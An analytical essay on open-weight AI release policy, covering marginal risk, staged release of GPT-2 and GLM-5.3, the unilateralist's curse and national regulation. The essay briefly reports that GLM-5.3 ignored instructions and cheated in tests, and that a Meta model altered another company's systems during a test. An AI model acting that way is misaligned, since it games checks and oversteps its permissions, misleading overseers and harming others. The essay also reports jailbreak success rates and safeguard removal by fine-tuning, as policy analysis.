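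The critic corrects Krueger's arithmetic, but the corrected numbers also show what is wrong with relying on marginal risk alone. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 points of risk. Those contributions total 8.64 points, so more than 80 points of the risk are not attributed to any developer. The critic agreed that the scenario was terrible and that such calculations ignore the possibility of cooperation.

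Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at that mine. Some legal systems nevertheless hold all five operators responsible.

Another reply was that Krueger had misunderstood developers' motives. On this view, people who build advanced AI justify their work by the belief that their involvement improves the chances of a good outcome, not by the claim that they add little risk. Krueger answered that the criticism was aimed at the growing use of marginal risk in institutions, whatever individuals believed. The company clauses show that institutions do use the marginal risk argument, although Anthropic's policy relies on both arguments.

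### Why developers still use it

The best practical defence of assessing marginal risk is that absolute risk is hard to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody has good data on how often a given model would cause one. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *MARIA* about organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. Data on the outcomes is often unavailable, delayed or expensive, so it can be more practical to compare the AI directly with the existing process.

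A simple formula shows why this works. Suppose that

risk = number of attackers × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success.

If a new model raises an attacker's chance of success from 12% to 13%, the risk grows by about 8%. The developer can work this out without knowing how many attackers there are or how much harm each would do, as long as the release changes neither.

Knowing that a release would increase expected deaths by 8% isn't enough to decide whether the increase is acceptable. That is less than one additional death a year if existing models would cause 10 a year on average, but about 800 if they would cause 10,000. Someone therefore has to estimate, at least roughly, how many deaths existing models would cause.

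Comparison also works best when the new system replaces the old one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. When a railway replaces its signals under that principle, the total risk should not rise. A new open-weight model is added to the old ones, which people can keep using, so a model that is no riskier than the others can still increase the total risk. The paper contrasts the transport principle with the approach of the British nuclear industry, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, regardless of the risk at other plants. AI developers cannot measure risk that precisely, but they can at least report whether the estimated total is rising.

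Developers also argue that one company achieves little by holding back alone. Anthropic's policy makes this argument about companies that train and deploy advanced models. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

A developer can argue that publishing a model's weights adds little risk because people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. This argument is strong when an equivalent model is already public. It is weaker when the developer only expects someone else to publish one soon, because even a few months' delay can help defenders who are ready to use the time. It does not work when the model would be the most dangerous one available to download, because releasing it would raise the baseline of publicly available capabilities.

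### What a developer should disclose

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers make clear which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. A developer that wants others to trust its claim of low marginal risk should therefore disclose:

- the kind of misuse and the attacker it has in mind
- the models and tools in the baseline, the date of the comparison, and whether each model is open-weight or hosted
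- whether it gave the models in the baseline the same fine-tuning and tools as its own
- any difference in cost or ease of use
- the size of the increase, with its margin of error
- the total increase since a fixed date
- the benefits, measured against the same baseline
- the assumptions that would change the conclusion if they turned out to be wrong.

For the made-up model in the table, the developer could report that a novice's chance of success with it is 13%, compared with 12% with the best open-weight model on the day of the test and 4% with the best AI of 2023. The developer would add that both current models had the same fine-tuning, that the margin of error was 3 points, and that the new model was cheaper to run. A reader would then know that the release might add as much as 4 points to a novice's chance of success, twice the developer's own limit.

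## Releasing a model in stages

A developer that is unsure how much risk a release would add can let a few people use the model, watch what happens, and then decide whether to let in more. Researchers call this staged release. It splits one decision into several, most of which the developer can reverse, so it can learn from the early stages before deciding whether to publish the weights, which it cannot undo.

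### Six steps towards public weights

A developer can skip or combine these steps.

| Step | Who gains access | What the developer can learn | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees | How the model behaves in everyday work, with and without safeguards | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted testers | Chosen experts and security teams | Dangerous abilities and flaws that employees missed | Yes, though testers keep what they found |
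| Monitored hosted access | Customers | Uses nobody predicted, and ways around the safeguards | It can end access but not undo harm |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who want to modify the model | What people change, and how easily safeguards fail | Yes, as long as the modified weights stay with the host |
| Gated download | Approved people, who get a full copy | How the model runs elsewhere, if recipients report back | Not reliably |
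| Public weights | Anyone | What users and researchers choose to disclose | No |

Employees can try versions of a model that nobody outside the company should have. But they are few, and hardly any of them want to cause harm. Outside testers bring skills the company lacks, and some can use the model for defence before attackers get it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

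Hosted access brings in many more people, who use the model for purposes the developer never thought of. The problem with OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o became clear only at this stage.

Hosted fine-tuning is the stage most like publishing the weights, because customers can change how the model behaves, but the host can still see their training data and delete the result. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this as a stage would usually not restrict the data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. People with bad intentions would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. But if they knew that the weights would be public in a month, they might wait and train the model unobserved.

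With a gated download, the developer depends on every approved recipient to keep the files private. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked about a week after the company began offering it to approved researchers in February 2023. If each of n recipients has the same independent chance p of leaking a model, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights. The chance of a leak is then about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. A developer should therefore treat a gated download for a large group as publication, and finish its tests before granting access.

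Weights can also leak at an earlier stage of release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Some researchers are looking for ways to let people run a model without holding all of it in usable form. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, tie the model to secure hardware, or encrypt it so that it works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Casper and colleagues describe serious obstacles to each approach. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small number of withheld layers, and constant traffic between user and server slows the model down. Secure hardware is too specialised for many developers. The encryption methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while GLM-5.3 has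 753 billion.

However many steps come before it, publication remains irreversible.

### GPT-2, the original case

Staged release of language models began with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company at first held back the full version because it worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

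OpenAI staged the release more by model size than by access. Each of the four releases was irreversible, but the company could see what people did with a weaker model before it released a stronger one.

During those nine months, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had died down by mid-May. It also found a few explicit plans for misuse, but no sign that anyone had carried them out on a large scale. OpenAI acknowledged that it could easily have missed skilled groups, such as those working for states.

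It also gave four outside institutions early access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news stories that they had picked from the models' best output. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and stories from the two largest versions around 75% of the time, similar to real New York Times articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. This result came before the last release and suggested that the largest model would add relatively little.

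A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with the ideology. The fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise. In May, a simple OpenAI detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. By November, OpenAI had a better detector that reached about 95% on text from the largest model.

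Meanwhile, other people were replicating GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy. It had already described the model and released a smaller version, which made it less useful to withhold the larger ones, since motivated people could build them themselves.

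People disagreed at the time about whether the delay achieved anything, and the question is still hard to settle. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced the fake-news generator GROVER, argued that publishing large generators helps defenders, because in its tests a generator was the best detector of such text. GROVER was also released gradually. OpenAI's results partly contradicted the paper's argument, because a detector built on a different kind of model did better than one built on GPT-2.

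The low level of misuse may mean that people used the nine months to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Nobody can tell which, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The delay did lead to detectors, a public set of GPT-2's outputs and several studies by outsiders. It may also have influenced other developers, as Leahy's change of mind suggests. These are reasonable results for a nine-month delay, but they aren't evidence that it prevented harm.

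OpenAI also never said what finding would have made it keep the largest model private, only that actual misuse would affect when it made its decisions.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it made by further training GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it released in June. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. But Z.ai writes in its *GLM-5.3* model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The biggest gains were in exploiting flaws, which DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as an unintended result of the training.

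Z.ai's own tests gave these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, developing attacks on real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, attack tasks solved out of 869, with six hours for each | 39 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was thus about as good as a leading closed model at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. It still scored more than three times as high on ExploitGym as its predecessor, which anyone could already download.

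Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the hosted GLM-5.3 model from the first day. Z.ai said it would publish the weights two weeks later, after a safety evaluation and some hardening of the model. According to 杨 (Yang, 2026) in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, the aim was to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence. Z.ai restricted the sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

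eWeek also quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay by safety. Concordia AI has written a risk framework together with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a complete outsider, but the observation seems fair. Z.ai could have published the weights at once, as it had done with less capable models.

Most of the protections Z.ai described are applied by whoever hosts the model. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified the model after publication.

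On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a public register of vulnerabilities that security teams had found with GLM models. It listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. More than 1,000 were serious. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an outside company, Clouditera Security, submitted 56% of the findings, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted another 325. On August 18, only 53 had been disclosed publicly, and the other 2,383 were still under embargo to give maintainers time to fix them before attackers learned of them.

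Z.ai published the weights on the evening of August 28, exactly two weeks after the announcement. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), reports that the licence lets people run the model themselves, fine-tune it and use it commercially. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, so the requirement might affect a large cloud company but not a criminal group.

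### What the two weeks changed

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the evaluation changed the published model. Z.ai's model card gives the same three cybersecurity scores as the launch announcement and no results from the extra two weeks of testing, so it offers no comparison of the model before and after. The matching scores don't prove that the hardening failed, because Z.ai may have reused the earlier ones.

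Later tests by others suggest that much of the model's attacking ability remained. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on October 30 that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the hardening reduced this ability at all, it still left GLM-5.3 far more capable than GLM-5.2.

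Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks that each required several stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions and, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), sometimes cheated. Such behavior could cause trouble even for an honest user.

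Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and has a commercial interest in this comparison. But Fasano and colleagues also cite outside evidence of the model's abilities, a September 17 assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

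However, some evidence suggests that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. DeepLearning.AI points to a joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 in July. The model did not run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so on about 20 with their safeguards off. The result is less reassuring about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with Kimi K3's 32.2%.

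Nobody appears to have publicly traced a real attack to GLM-5.3 so far, which is mildly good news. But three months is a short time, and Z.ai has no usage records from people who run the model on their own machines.

On this evidence, the delay gave security partners a brief head start and set a useful precedent. No public evidence shows that the delay changed the model or could have changed the decision to publish it.

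### Thinking Machines' proposal

Thinking Machines proposes that developers choose the most open option the evidence supports at each stage, and use what they learn from each release to decide on the next. The company lists monitored hosted access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting of defenders as possible stages, and it began with hosted access for its Inkling 2 Small.

Under this rule, the developer must assess whether the model is safe, including what it could do with its guardrails removed. The developer must also assess whether the ecosystem is ready, meaning whether organisations can patch their systems early, catch attacks in progress and use AI in their own defence. Thinking Machines recognises that these two aims conflict, because defenders need capable models to prepare, but giving more defenders access may also let in more attackers.

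An advantage of the rule over a simple choice between open and closed is that the developer must justify each restriction as well as each release. A company could not keep a harmless model closed for commercial reasons and claim to be acting out of caution. The rule also fits the idea that a developer should put off an irreversible release only while it is learning something.

But Thinking Machines does not say how much evidence is enough. A developer that moves too early from vetted testers to hosted access can move back, but it cannot undo publishing the weights. "The most open option the evidence supports" should therefore require only fairly weak evidence for the reversible steps and much stronger evidence for a gated download or publication.

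The company adds that the stages have to move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. That is true, but it is also a convenient conclusion for a company in a hurry to release its model.

### What a stage can miss

A stage can easily be too short for maintainers to repair their software. Ten days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, about 98% of the flaws in its register were still under embargo. Maintainers may have quietly fixed some of them, and attackers could already have looked for them with GLM-5.2. But publication gave everyone a much better tool for turning such flaws into attacks when much of the repair work was probably unfinished. Under Commey's baseline assumptions about the speed of attackers and defenders, a two-week head start is enough only about 3% of the time.

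Defenders who used Claude Mythos Preview had a longer head start. Fasano and colleagues judge that a similarly capable open-weight model arrived about five months after Anthropic's announcement. That kind of head start is shrinking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute found that recent leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

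Two weeks can also be too short for testing. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai released the model, and for GLM-5.3, it published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out. Neither assessment could have informed a decision Z.ai made in two weeks, unless CAISI had received the model earlier. Some harms depend on how people and institutions behave, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research into them takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

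Some misuse is too rare to show up in a small group. If 1,000 people test a model and none of them seriously misuses it, the true rate of serious misuse among people like them could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Among 400,000 users, that would be 1,200 people. Z.ai's model card shows 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, although some people and automated systems will have downloaded it many times. The calculation is also too optimistic for the public, because developers vet testers to keep out the people most likely to cause harm.

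The same is true of misuse that requires modifying the model. During a month of hosted access, the developer can learn a good deal about people who ask the model for help, but little about someone who would spend a month retraining it. The developer has to imitate that person with a malicious fine-tuning test, or pay outside teams to do so on the developer's servers.

Commercial pressure makes it harder to act on bad evaluation results. At the launch, Z.ai announced that it would publish GLM-5.3 and roughly when, before it had finished the evaluation that was supposed to come first. It was also under competitive and financial pressure. Kimi K3 had equal scores on a widely used index of AI abilities, Z.ai's shares fell by almost 4% on the day of the launch, and an analyst quoted by eWeek called the company's commercial position "completely unsustainable". Announcing a further delay would have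 hurt a company in that position. When OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025, it gave no new date, which made it easier to wait for a result.

A staged release can exclude people who would have found problems. Researchers who study a model's inner workings generally need the weights, and those without the right connections may not get early access. For GPT-2, OpenAI reached agreements with four partners after extensive negotiations. Testers may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the developer if it can exclude them from the next round. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. Testers would then depend less on the developer's goodwill, and the board could look for people whose uses the developer had not thought of.

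Releasing in stages is worth these drawbacks when a model is a large advance on what people can already download, or when the developer doubts its own tests. For a model only slightly better than existing ones, a long series of stages would delay the benefits and teach the developer very little.

### When a stage counts as a test

Giving a model to a few people first is a test only if the developer has a question to answer, a measure that answers it, and a result that would stop the release. The developer should set all three before the stage begins, because afterwards it will be tempted to find whatever happened acceptable.

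Here is how a developer might do this for a model like GLM-5.3. The limits are made up, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

| Stage | Question | Measure | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Has hardening reduced the model's ability to attack? | ExploitGym tasks solved after testers remove the refusals | More than 60 of 869 |
| Monitored hosted access | Do people find dangerous uses that the tests did not cover? | Confirmed cases in a random sample of monitored use | One serious case of a new kind, until the developer has tested for it |
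| Hosted fine-tuning | How easily can a skilled team undo the hardening? | The lowest cost at which an invited team restores the lost ability | Less than $10,000 |
| Last check before publication | Have defenders repaired what the model can find? | Share of the serious flaws in the register that maintainers have fixed | Less than 90% |

The limit of 60 tasks allows a modest increase over the 39 solved by GLM-5.2, which was already public. GLM-5.3 solved 130 before it was hardened. Z.ai's stated aim of limiting attacks while preserving defence was reasonable, but to test whether the hardening had achieved it, the company would have had to decide beforehand what score was too high and then measure the model again.

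OpenAI did better with GPT-2 in that it had clear questions, such as whether people could recognise the model's text and whether anyone was misusing it, and it published what it measured. But it did not specify a result that would have stopped the next release.

A developer also has to decide what it will do if a stage fails. It could train the model further and repeat the stage, wait until defenders have caught up, or keep the model hosted indefinitely. All of these are easier if it has promised customers that it will decide by a certain date, rather than that it will release the weights by then. Some stages will then last longer than planned, and others can end early because there is already enough evidence.

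## Who decides, and what happens when many developers decide separately

A developer that sets a limit before release and sticks to it controls only its own model. When several developers have comparable models, checks before release therefore protect the public only as well as the least strict developer's checks do. Suppose Z.ai had adopted the limit of 60 ExploitGym tasks and kept GLM-5.3 on its servers. If another company had set its limit at 150 and published the weights of a comparable model, attackers could have downloaded that one instead.

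In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations compare how three developers released open-weight models. Before deciding to publish gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it by training it to be as dangerous as possible. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Both companies may have had good reasons to think their models were safe, but outsiders had to take their word for it.

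### The unilateralist's curse

Careful developers can produce the same result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm, but each may misjudge that. The unilateralist's curse is that a harmful step will be taken if even one member is too optimistic about it.

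If each of N developers has the same independent chance p of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, then

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If five developers decide independently and each has a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. To reduce the figure for five developers to 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

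Nobody in this model is greedy or biased towards publishing. The average of the five judgements may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic developer determines whether the weights are published. Commercial pressure would make things worse by raising p.

Developers also differ in how careful they are. If four of them each have a 2% chance of wrongly publishing and the fifth has a 40% chance, the chance that at least one publishes is 45%. If the four careful developers never made a mistake, it would still be 40%.

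The replication of GPT-2 followed this pattern. OpenAI and Connor Leahy held back, but students at Brown University published their replica, so the most willing group decided for the other two. The students may well have been right to publish, since OpenAI found little misuse.

### When developers make the same mistakes

The 41% applies if developers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely because they use some of the same public tests and read one another's research. If all five relied entirely on one flawed test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that a dangerous model gets out would be 10%. If they shared a judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be about 25%.

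When developers make the same mistakes, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but their agreement is also less reassuring. If five developers' similar models all pass the same test, that is little more evidence of safety than one model passing.

One developer's decision can also influence the next, through comparisons of marginal risk and through competitor clauses.

### When one refusal is enough

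By the same arithmetic, a safe model is more likely to be withheld if any one party can block its release. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the mirror image of the curse and cite the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. If five reviewers all had to approve a model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe one, they would block 41% of safe models.

The table compares four ways of deciding whether to publish, using the payoffs from the earlier worked example. A tenth of models are dangerous, and the payoff is 10 for publishing a safe model and −60 for publishing a dangerous one. Five developers have equivalent models, and everyone who judges them has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, whether the models are safe or dangerous.

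| Who decides | Dangerous model gets out | Safe model is held back | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can publish | 41% | Almost never | 6.5 |
| Any one of the five can block | Almost never | 41% | 5.3 |
| One reviewer decides for all | 10% | 10% | 7.5 |
| A majority of the five decides | 0.9% | 0.9% | 8.9 |

A majority vote among five reviewers works best because three of them rarely make the same mistake. If all five rely on the same test, though, a majority vote does no better than a single reviewer.

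Giving everyone a veto is the worst rule at these stakes. It becomes better than letting anyone publish only if the harm from a dangerous model exceeds 90, and better than a majority vote only if that harm exceeds about 4,200. A model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction might cause harm above even the higher figure.

### Ways to lift the curse

Developers have no body that could hold such a vote and enforce the result, but they can still share evidence before they decide, as Leahy did by talking to other researchers. This is harder between competitors, and harder still when the evidence itself shows how to misuse a model.

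A developer can also discount its own optimism by asking what it would believe if it learned that every other developer with a comparable model had decided not to publish. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, a lone developer should publish whenever it estimates that the net benefit is above zero. With two developers, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54 times the typical size of an error, and with four, only if it is above the typical size of an error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the curse depends on how the people involved reason and is not inherent in collective action. But a company about to launch a product has little incentive to discount its own optimism.

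The remaining option is to let someone else decide. A developer can still believe that its model is safe but follow the group's decision. An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards acting. A more sensible rule is to defer to existing laws and customs where they prevent people from acting alone. Some scientific journals did something similar when they agreed to screen papers that might help people develop biological weapons.

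*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support so much deference, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Plenty of progress began with someone who ignored the majority. The objection is a good reason not to require consensus for every release, but it is weaker when nobody can undo a mistake. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin brought a couple of dozen rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

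### Three zones

A developer that wants a rule can take one from the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI (Tse and colleagues), which sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow what happens through whatever feedback is available |
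| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take precautions | Restrict or stage access, for example by admitting vetted researchers or hosting the model while considering publication |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an unacceptable outcome in an area such as cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

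Open-weight models differ most from hosted ones in the yellow zone. Most of the precautions that make a yellow model tolerable work only while the developer hosts it, so for an open-weight model, yellow means roughly that the weights are not yet ready to release.

If a published model turns out to be red, the developer can no longer suspend its release. Tse and colleagues prescribe a shift to "ecosystem-level responses", which depend on hosting platforms, companies that build on the model and others. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm. A developer unsure whether its model is yellow or red therefore has good reason to treat it as red until it knows more.

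The framework also calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit if a model surpasses the best closed models, but only lighter checks if it is well below them. Those lighter checks could be too lenient now that the best closed models can find and exploit serious software flaws. An open-weight model could be well behind them and still be the most dangerous one that anyone can download.

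The three colour zones don't solve the unilateralist's curse, because each developer still judges for itself which zone its model belongs in. Shared thresholds would help, but Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out thresholds specific to open-weight models.

### Tiers of access

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose in *Beyond the Binary* that government AI safety institutes, rather than developers, should set the thresholds and tests, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Each developer could then open a model only as far as it had shown to be safe.

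Most models would stay fully open. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, through an application process like the UK Biobank's for health data. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may not fit any safe tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

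The comparison with medical data is imperfect because a leak from a health database harms mainly the people in it, while one leaked copy of a model's weights amounts to publishing them. The sandbox is therefore the safer of the two restricted tiers for the most dangerous models.

The proposal also doesn't say where the thresholds should be, and experts may disagree. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the US National Academies and one by the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But RAND, which looked at general models, was much more alarmed than the National Academies, which looked mainly at specialised design tools. Two reviewers who had each read a different report might put the same model in different tiers.

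### From monitoring to a framework that leaves out open weights

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. On July 30, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the weights of models then available (NTIA, 2024). It found too little evidence to justify restrictions then or to rule them out for later models.

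NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act once a model crossed them. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a new ability appearing in closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. Restrictions work best within that period. But NTIA warned that the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after the release that the restriction would have stopped.

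Monitoring made sense as a way to keep options open if the government built the capacity to act in time. President Trump rescinded the order behind the report in January 2025, and by that July the United States still had no enforceable rules for open-weight models, according to Özcan and colleagues. Meanwhile, the time left to prepare for models' cyber capabilities was shrinking.

In June 2026, Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. Officials showed the framework to selected companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework states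 that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

That may change, because officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to do so. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as something outsiders did not know. The White House does not appear to have publicly confirmed the addition by early December.

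As far as outsiders can tell, the government reviews closed models, which their developers can still withdraw, but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that being available to more people is no reason to exempt the newer model from review.

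The practical reason for the exclusion is that the framework relies on cooperation from American companies. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Nvidia and others had also campaigned against restrictions on open models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models that recommends building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying to keep open weights available.

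### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act applies to open weights. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. According to Tse and colleagues, these developers must evaluate their models, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if they publish the weights under an open licence. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model can become subject to the same duties.

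A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because they can hardly monitor a model after publishing it. The EU began enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a consultancy.

These duties come closer to a common minimum than the US framework does, but they do not create a licensing system. Each developer assesses its own model, so two companies can still reach different conclusions about similar models.

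China's rules matter here because Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. TC260, a national standards committee, goes further in its AI Safety Governance Framework by calling on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and specify prohibited uses, as Tse and colleagues report. This is advice, and malicious users can ignore a list of prohibited uses. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to 凤凰网 (ifeng). It is still unclear how a future law would treat the publication of weights.

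### Should an outside reviewer decide?

An outside reviewer could replace many separate chances of error with one. In the earlier table, five developers deciding separately released a dangerous model 41% of the time. Even a single reviewer four times as likely as each developer to misjudge the model would release it slightly less often. The reviewer would also have no product to sell and could compare models from several companies.

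Some critics consider such a review pointless because people can strip the safeguards from any model that passes. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to release closed models without safeguards. A stronger reply is that the reviewer can run a malicious fine-tuning test.

Delay is a more serious problem. If the review delayed release long enough to lose a fifth of the benefit, the value of a single reviewer would fall from 7.5 to 5.9, which is less than the value of letting anyone publish. A review of 30 days looks feasible, since CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's release. But the government would need enough staff to review every important model this quickly, and The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* describes its testing agency as fragile.

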